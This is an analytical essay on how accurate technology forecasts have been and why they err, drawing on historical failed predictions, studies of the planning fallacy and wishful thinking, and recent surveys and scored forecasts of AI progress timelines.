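Some famous predictions were too pessimistic. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in any form of flight except ballooning. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in December 1903, so Wilbur's slip factor was about 2/50 = 0.04. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team had a working chain reaction nine years later. In January 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later.

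Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have used stories like these as evidence that experts can dismiss a technology shortly before it arrives. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* examines their examples from aviation and nuclear physics. Aird thinks the examples support the claim less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky imply.

A few years before Fermi ran the first reactor, he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when asked for a number, he said 10%. A person who gives 10% to ten different events should expect one of them to happen. To tell whether Fermi was badly calibrated, we would need a sample of his other predictions that weren't picked for being wrong. One reader replied to Aird that a badly worded forecast misleads the public as much as a mistaken one. That is a fair complaint about how experts communicate, but we can't judge their private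 estimates from it.

Aird also suspects that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Rutherford's remark helped to prove him wrong, because it annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard into working out how a chain reaction could happen. Aird first thought this made the failure less surprising. A critic replied that technology looks even harder to predict if a forecast can prompt someone to prove it wrong, and Aird partly accepted the point. The Wright story is weak for a different reason: Wilbur made his gloomy remark once, in private, during years of work on flight.

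Woolley isn't among Aird's cases, but his remark needs similar care. He reportedly objected that nobody would put up the money and that it would be better spent on telescopes. So his mistake was the opposite of the one NASA's planners made in 1969, when they assumed that Congress would keep paying.

Aird's more important doubt is about how people choose these stories. He would give the same four cases much more weight if they were the first four someone drew at random from the history of technology. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that even hand-picked cases are informative if the pool is small. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of those technologies took almost everyone by surprise. This argument is sound, but experts could still have been too optimistic about most of the other 98.

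A forecast looks foolish only when it turns out wrong, whether it dismissed a technology that later arrived or gave a date that the technology missed. Nobody makes popular lists of the people who correctly doubted a machine that never worked. Counting the famous optimists and pessimists therefore can't show which mistake is more common. To find out, researchers need to select forecasts without looking at the outcomes.

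### What the systematic studies found

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second highest. About 45% met this standard. Forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers did well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did badly.

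To judge that result, we need to know how sure Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found their remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the first hundred higher probabilities than that. If they gave each one 90%, their average Brier score is 0.45. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a better score of 0.25.

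By Albright's count, at least 55% of the innovations had not arrived by 2000, which looks like a bias towards early dates. But the test could hardly have found the opposite bias, because Kahn and Wiener would get full credit for something they expected in 1995 that came in 1975. The experts also graded only what was on the list, so technologies that Kahn and Wiener had failed to foresee did not lower their score.

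*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) looked for events that came earlier than forecast as well as later. It counted a forecast as successful if the error was no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years met this test, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allows a larger error in years for a longer wait. Forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it.

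This is the most direct evidence against a general bias towards early dates, but it has two gaps. Fye and colleagues discarded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their result provides little evidence about the long-range forecasts most relevant to fusion or human-level AI. Researchers also can't compare a predicted wait with the actual one until the event happens, so forecasts of events that still haven't happened are hard to include, even though they may be the worst early errors.

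Accuracy figures also leave out vague forecasts. A related study for the US Department of Defense began with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. The study's accuracy figures therefore excluded more than half of the original forecasts.

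*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better record. It covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a product for sale or equipment in at least experimental use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Some of the forecasts were that a technology would not be available, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms.

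Kott and Perconti's scoring was more lenient than Fye's. Under Fye's rule, a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 was correct only if the technology arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would count it as correct even if the technology arrived in 2005, fifteen years early. This difference in rules may explain part of the gap between 76% and 14%. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the forecasters sound surer than they had been. They did not count the technologies that the forecasters missed.

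In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) chose three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for something other than accurate forecasting. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction, and its researchers searched about a third of it in eight weeks. Of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and had a clear result, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, for a total of 171 out of 389. Another 69 predictions were near misses or too ambiguous to count.

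Some of their wrong predictions were clearly too early. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. But Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed there by 2014. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the researchers usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. This makes the study a better test of what the writers thought possible than of when they expected it.

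Karnofsky concludes that the three writers did about as well as a thoughtful amateur would at most things. He had a stake in the question because he had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that such long-range predictions are worthless. He is right that being overconfident is different from having nothing useful to say. He also cites two reviews of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, which found about as many hits as misses for 2009 but almost three times as many misses as hits for 2019. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil too aggressive overall.

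| Study | Forecasts | Counted as right if | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100 innovations, up to 33 years ahead | judged to have happened by 2000 | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years ahead | within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | ready by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |
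| Karnofsky | 389 by three writers, at least 30 years ahead | judged correct | 44% |

These studies don't establish a general bias towards early dates. Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil expected too much too soon, but Fye and colleagues found no bias in either direction, and most of the military technologies were ready on time. There is stronger evidence that long-range forecasters were overconfident, at least for Kahn and Wiener, whose confidence Muehlhauser could estimate.

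The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because nobody knows how hard each set of predictions was. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wanted to compare old forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, but such baselines rarely exist. Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Muehlhauser also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too.

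The studies agree most closely on which subjects people forecast well. Albright's experts approved of about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication, but fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Albright attributes his result to steady trends, already visible in 1967, towards cheaper and more capable computers. Such trends help forecasters predict how fast computers will be, and when a product that depends on speed will become affordable. Simon and Minsky could also see computers improving, but had no comparable trend for how much of human intelligence a program could reproduce.

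## Separating wishful thinking from the other causes of error

Herbert Simon wanted intelligent machines and predicted them too early, but his wish may not have caused his error. Somebody who dreaded such machines but knew no more about the problem than he did might have given the same date. The cause matters when we judge a current forecast, because listening to people who don't share the wish helps if early dates come from wishes, but those people will be just as wrong if the dates come from ignorance of the difficulty.

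### What each explanation predicts

Wishful thinking is one of four common explanations for forecast dates that are too early. Another is the planning fallacy, underestimating how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. Some forecasters deliberately give an earlier date than they believe, to win money or support. Others don't know how much work remains.

| Explanation | Who should give dates that are too early | What should move those dates later |
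| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishful thinking | people who want the event | losing the wish |
| Planning fallacy | people working on the project themselves | comparing it with similar past projects |
| Deliberate overstatement | people seeking money or support, when they speak in public | privacy, or a penalty for being late |
| Honest ignorance | everyone with the same information, whatever they want | learning how hard the problem is |

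Ignorance tends to make predicted dates too early because people leave out the time needed for steps they can't see. But it can also make dates too late by hiding a shortcut, as it did for the physicists who dismissed nuclear power. Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because insights are hard to predict. AI forecasters may be worse off, since they don't even know which insights are missing.

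Projects can also run late without any lying or wishful thinking if funders favor short estimates. Suppose a reactor will take 20 years to build, and three honest teams estimate 10, 20 and 30 years, which is correct on average. A government that picks the fastest proposal will fund the team that said 10, and the project will take twice as long as promised.

### Students and their theses

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides the standard evidence for the planning fallacy. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit them. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slip factor of 1.64. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had given. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days,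 and fewer than half the students met them.

The true delay was longer, because the averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. Even so, students who predicted they would take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so multiplying every prediction by 1.64 would have given a fairly good forecast.

All the students presumably wanted to finish soon, so this result can't separate the planning fallacy from wishful thinking. A later experiment by the same researchers comes closer to separating them. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away and varied what the students thought about before predicting when they would finish.

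| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Described how past assignments had gone | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Also imagined this assignment going the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

The researchers randomly assigned students to the three groups, so the groups should have been about equally keen to finish early. Wanting to finish early therefore can't by itself explain why one group was realistic on average, though it may still have helped the others ignore their own records. Students who finished late tended to blame causes that were temporary or specific to that assignment, which gave them no reason to expect the same trouble next time. In a separate study by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald (1997), people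 who expected a tax refund were more optimistic about finishing their tax returns than people who didn't.

Connecting the past to the present removed the students' overall bias toward optimism, but their errors were as large as before. Some predictions were now too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

Outsiders weren't more accurate either. Buehler and colleagues asked another 123 students to predict when somebody from the first group would finish. These observers saw that person's prediction, along with their plans, their record on past assignments or both. They guessed 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days later than the actual finish. Nearly half mentioned the person's past when explaining their guess, compared with 2% of the people doing the work. Observers who saw only the plans still guessed 8.0 days, so their caution didn't come entirely from knowing the record.

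These results fit the Space Shuttle and the space station better than they fit early AI. NASA's engineers knew that other large projects had run late. Simon had no earlier attempts at a thinking machine to ignore, so his mistake looks more like ignorance than the planning fallacy. People outside a project can also be too pessimistic, as the observers were, so their scepticism is not always reliable.

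### Bets on beads, cards and football

To show that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing the evidence. Bar-Hillel and Budescu tried this in seven experiments and mostly failed to find the effect (*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, 1993).

In four of them, people looked at a two-coloured grid or jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when they stood to gain from that colour than when they stood to lose. In two more, people read stories about contestants, such as firms competing for a contract. Making one contestant more appealing didn't raise its estimated chance of winning, but promising readers money if that contestant won had a slight effect. Finally, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points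 in a week. Those who stood to gain from a large move gave no higher estimates than those who stood to gain from a small one.

*Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) describes the pair's 2007 review, for which they found only 30 experiments that manipulated people's desire for an outcome. The clearest effect came from a card game. An experimenter tells people what share of a deck is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then asks whether the next card will be marked. People say "yes" more often when a marked card would win them money. The effect is largest when half the cards are marked, and paying people to be accurate doesn't shrink it.

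When experimenters asked for the probability of a marked card instead of a yes or no, the effect of desire vanished. Krizan and Windschitl explain that when people have to guess and have no reason to favor either answer, they guess the one they'd like to be true. Their own experiments with trivia questions support this. Desire barely affected people's answers, except when the questions were so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible.

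That exception could matter for AI, because Michie wrote in 1973 that the field had no objective basis for its dates. Someone who must name one year for human-level AI and finds 2040 and 2070 equally plausible may pick the one they prefer. Asking for probabilities might reduce this, though results from experiments with a deck of cards may not apply to a research program. The reviewed experiments included no yes-or-no predictions about events that don't depend purely on chance, and only seven sets of probability estimates for such events. Those seven showed an effect overall, but it varied a lot.

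Sports fans provide much stronger evidence of wishful thinking. Massey et al. (2011) had football fans predict games throughout a season, paid them for accuracy and let them see the results. According to MindBlog's summary (2011), the fans were as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks, and four different tests linked their optimism to what they wanted. The researchers had expected experience to teach fans which teams were strong, but also to give them reasons to favour their own.

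Football fans who predict a win for their favourite team might only be showing loyalty, so Simmons and Massey (2012) offered large rewards for correct predictions. Fans were still much more likely than neutral people to predict a win for that team, and their answers to follow-up questions suggested that they believed it. A real, long-standing attachment may therefore bias beliefs in a way that a small laboratory prize can't. AI researchers have that kind of attachment to their field, and they get far less feedback than football fans do.

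The comparison is limited because Krizan and Windschitl reserve "wishful thinking" for events that people can't influence. A fan can't change the result of a game, but a researcher who expects success may be counting on their own extra effort. That expectation can still be wrong for the same reasons as the students' predictions.

### Dates that win money

Large building projects are the usual examples of deliberately optimistic forecasts. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 for $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million. It took about 16 years instead of 6, a slip factor of about 2.7. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of such projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to get political approval.

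The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has argued most forcefully that low estimates can be deliberate. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes his comparison of predicted and actual costs across a large sample of projects. Flyvbjerg argues that honest estimates should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and that the errors should shrink as planners gain experience. When estimates stay too low for decades, he suspects that promoters are misleading the people who pay.

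One-sided errors alone can't prove deliberate overstatement. The students also erred in one direction and didn't learn from experience, though they had no funding to win. A government that always picks the lowest bid will keep seeing cost overruns even if every bidder is honest. To prove that overstatement was deliberate, we need evidence that what people told their sponsors differed from what they believed. The closest case in the spaceflight record is from 1989, when the head of NASA had most copies of his staff's cost estimate shredded. He was hiding a high estimate rather than inventing a low one, but this does show a manager worrying about how Congress would react to an honest number.

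For AI, the best evidence is an admission by Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Winston said that when AI funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a new fad would end in disappointment as the earlier one had.

Winston was an insider speaking against his field's interest, so his remark deserves weight. But he didn't say who had exaggerated, or whether they had exaggerated dates or only what their programs could do. The pressure also didn't affect everyone equally. John McCarthy gave his range of five to 500 years even while he was seeking military money.

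The 1970s offer a rough test of Winston's account. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered the MIT laboratory in 1974 as growing explosively, but a few years later "the problems were looking more difficult". Muehlhauser's sources agree that by about then most AI researchers had become wary of early dates. They still wanted intelligent machines, and some needed money more than ever, since the British government had ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. If wishful thinking or the need for funds had been the main cause of the early dates, researchers would probably have kept giving them. It's more likely that they became careful because they had learned how hard the problem was. The evidence isn't conclusive, because sponsors may also have stopped believing exaggerations, leaving researchers little reason to make them.

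Today's fusion companies have a reason to promise early dates. They have to raise a great deal of money before they can sell any electricity, and a venture-capital fund usually has to repay its own investors after about ten years, so a start-up that expects to succeed in 25 years has little to offer it. Even if no founder lies, the money goes to those who sincerely believe they can succeed within ten years, and more cautious founders don't get it. Musk's dates for Mars could come from sincere belief, salesmanship or both, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

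AI companies also need investors and talented staff, and predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon helps attract both. But unlike fusion companies, they already have products to sell, so investors can look at sales as well as promises. An early date may also alarm the public and encourage governments to regulate. AI executives therefore have more mixed incentives than fusion executives, though those raising money for a larger computer still have a strong reason to say that it will soon pay off.

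### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

The most specific charge of wishful thinking against AI forecasters is that they hope AI will save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two matched closely. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) turned this into a "law" named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, but Maes hadn't kept the data.

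Kelly did his own search for predictions of the "Singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. He reported that half of the forecasters expected it before they died, assuming they lived to 100. This is weak support for Maes's stronger claim that the predicted dates fell close to the end of the forecasters' lives. A forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, so almost any forecast of the next few decades falls within their lifetime.

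Armstrong and Sotala tested that stronger claim on their collection of human-level AI predictions. For each forecaster whose lifespan they could estimate, they calculated:

gap = predicted year of AI − expected year of death

If the law holds, the gaps between the predicted year and the predictor's expected year of death should cluster around zero. I. J. Good was born in 1916, so if we assume he would live 80 years, his expected year of death is 1996. His 1970 prediction of 1994 has a gap of −2, as we would expect if he hoped to be rescued, but his 1962 prediction of 1978 has a gap of −18, which doesn't fit that explanation.

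Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, 18% (11 of the 61 possible whole-year gaps) would have been that small by chance. In an earlier count, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and used only each person's first prediction. In that count, 19 forecasters expected AI during their lifetime and 27 after their death, which is a strange result if they were hoping AI would save them.

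AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* applies a different test to a later version of the collection. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a sixty-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was practically zero (−0.017).

The same figure also counts against a more cynical theory. Armstrong and Sotala mention the suggestion that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because the work then sounds relevant, but nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. In that case older forecasters could safely give shorter waits than younger ones, and they don't seem to. (A forecaster who relies on people forgetting the prediction needn't think about retirement at all, so the theory isn't dead.)

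The tests refute the popular version of the charge, at least for the forecasts people have gathered, but neither rules out wishful thinking in general. A young researcher may want AI early enough to help build it, and an old one may want to see a life's work succeed. AI Impacts also notes that the hope of avoiding death applies more directly to copying a mind into a computer than to human-level AI, so Maes could have been right about the group she studied.

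### People who fear AI, and people who want it to be late

Some people who expect AI soon are afraid of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Wishful thinking would have moved his estimate later.

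These cases show that people can expect AI soon without wanting it soon, but that doesn't make them neutral. A warning gets more attention if the danger is close, and organizations that work on the danger also need donors. Fear might also distort a forecast. Krizan and Windschitl describe a hypothesis by the psychologist Joachim Vosgerau that people mistake their agitation about an outcome for a sign that it is likely, whether they hope for it or dread it. If he's right, enthusiasts and alarmed critics could both predict AI too early, and it would be more useful to compare them with people who don't much care.

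Wishes and interests can also favour late dates. A translator or programmer may not want to believe that a machine will soon do their job. A scholar who has spent a career criticizing AI has a reputation to protect, and a company that dislikes regulation might say that dangerous systems are far off. Richard Woolley, the astronomer who dismissed space travel, reportedly wanted the money spent on telescopes instead. People who hope for a technology also sometimes predict a later date to protect themselves from disappointment.

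It's unfair to look for motives only among people whose dates seem too early. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. That would be worth knowing, but a correlation between hopes and expectations can arise without wishful thinking, as Krizan and Windschitl explain about elections. Someone impressed by recent AI systems may become both more hopeful and more likely to expect rapid progress, without either opinion causing the other.

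### How far to discount an interested forecaster

A motive makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and then somebody tells us it will happen. How far we should move depends on how often such a person would say so if it were true, and how often if it were false:

new chance = (0.3 × rate if true) / (0.3 × rate if true + 0.7 × rate if false)

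The rates in this table are invented:

| Who says "within ten years" | Rate if true | Rate if false | Our new chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disinterested researcher | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| An executive with a financial interest | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| An executive who always says it | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Even an executive who always says "within ten years" leaves our estimate at 30%, where it started. To lower it, we would need a reason to think that AI will take longer, and the executive's shareholdings are not such a reason. President Kennedy had strong political reasons to promise a Moon landing within the decade, and NASA still achieved it.

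Comparing what people say in public with what they say privately or anonymously would give better evidence of bias. If a company plans internally for human-level AI in 2045 while its chief executive tells investors 2030, the chief executive is overstating. Researchers could also follow people who join or leave AI companies and see whether their forecasts change when their financial interest changes. An earlier forecast after joining could also reflect better information, because new employees learn things that outsiders don't know. If they kept that forecast after leaving and selling their shares, financial interest would be a less likely explanation.

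The most direct method is to ask people with and without a stake in the outcome the same short-range questions, such as when a particular system will pass a particular test, and score both groups. If the actual waits are on average 1.5 times as long as company employees predicted, while outsiders are right on average, we can use that ratio to measure the employees' bias and roughly correct for it. If both groups are too early by the same factor, the likelier cause is something about the problem that neither group knew.

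## Checking whether recent AI forecasts repeat the old error

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will match people, and several organizations have begun to score short-range AI forecasts. We can use these records, which have no equivalent for the forecasts of the 1960s, to check whether AI forecasters still give dates that are too early, at least for events a few years away.

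### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence will have a 50% chance of being feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the next two. AI Impacts carried out the fourth in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below from the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

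| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Drift since last survey | Full automation of labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | −10 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | −4 | 2098 |

Over the whole period, the drift for high-level machine intelligence is (2042 − 2061) / 8.4 = −2.3, meaning the forecast date moved about 2.3 years earlier per year. In the old pattern, forecast dates moved later. Good's date for an intelligent machine did so between 1959 and 1970, and the expected date of a fusion demonstration plant slipped by almost a year for each year that passed.

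If the drift stayed at −2.3, the wait would shrink by 3.3 years each year, so the 17-year wait of December 2024 would last only 17 / 3.3 = 5.2 years, and the machine would arrive in early 2030. The trend is a poor basis for a forecast, because a researcher who expects to keep choosing earlier dates should choose the earlier date now. It shows only that researchers changed their minds several times in the same direction.

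Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. Researchers may have learned that the problem was easier than they had thought, or they may have overreacted to one impressive product. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the shift towards earlier dates. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions. The wording of the question matters more. In 2023, the forecast wait was 17 years when AI Impacts asked for the year of a 50% chance, and 34 years when it asked for the chance by given years. Even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years, so the shift was probably real.

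The dates for full automation of labor are much less steady. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved 28 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier. New evidence about AI shouldn't move the dates for two such similar events in opposite directions, so much of that movement is probably noise. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. In 2016, the median reply to one version of the question about high-level machine intelligence was 40 years, or 2056, five years earlier than the published date.

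AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. A survey with more company researchers might therefore give earlier dates, but it would also include more people with a financial interest in early dates.

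Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores users on accuracy, show a less regular pattern. In 2020 the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July 2026 it was October 2032, a drift of about −5. But the median for an easier question, about "weakly general AI", has recently moved later, from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. That is a delay of 16 months in 11 months, a drift of about 1.5.

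One year of drift on one question is weak evidence, especially on this website. The forecast date for weakly general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its GPT-3 language model in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell again in the spring of 2022, when Google published results from a larger model. The question requires one system to pass several tests, including a school exam, a video game and a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Some of the recent delay may reflect doubts that anyone will run all of those tests on one system.

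### Scores for the researchers' short-range forecasts

The 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good school essay and winning at poker. Their forecasts implied that about nine would be reached by February 2023. A post that month by the think tank Rethink Priorities judged that ten had been.

Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for somebody who answers 50% every time. The post also recalculated the score as if the researchers had given different dates:

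| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

These researchers' original dates scored best, whereas longer waits would have improved their score if they had been as over-optimistic as Simon. The differences are small for a sample of 32 forecasts, and some of the judgements are debatable, but this is the most direct evidence that short-range forecasts hadn't repeated the old error.

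Scott Alexander's 2023 *Asterisk* article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, reached a similar verdict on the 2016 forecasts. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast date and six that came later or hadn't yet come. His method favours early arrivals, because a milestone forecast for 2026 could already count as early in 2023 but couldn't yet count as late. Nine milestones forecast for 2026 were still unmet when he wrote, so a recount after that year could show a clear tendency for the forecast dates to be too early.

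Alexander judged the 2022 survey, which repeated the same questions, much more harshly. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than its median dates and none had arrived later. But the earliest of those dates was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he scored the forecasts. This makes the researchers look too cautious, through the same selection effect that makes old failed predictions look hasty.

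Part of his criticism still holds. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early. Three of the nine had already happened before AI Impacts sent out the survey, so respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder. For example, a program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the typical answer in 2022 was that this would take until 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months of the survey, though researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Because one product reached all five, they are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones.

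Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, a drift of 0.5 years per year. Alexander suspects that researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. That habit could have produced good forecasts in 2016 and bad ones in 2022, because by 2022 some milestones that still sounded five years away were only months away. If he's right, the 2016 forecasts scored well partly by luck.

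### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament with prizes for accurate forecasts of AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each result fell within the range forecasters had predicted. If the forecasters had no bias, results should land in the top half of that range about as often as in the bottom half.

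Across all the questions, the forecasts did repeat the old error. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI, since one tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers.

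The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, recruiting 169 people in 2022, some of them subject experts and some "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

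The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists. In late 2025 it asked them what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best AI system would solve. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

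The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. As a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of 15 right by luck about one time in twenty. The reader also noted that the earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

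A more recent result points the same way. The research organization METR estimates how long a software task can be before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. When the institute's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model with an estimate of 3.1 hours.

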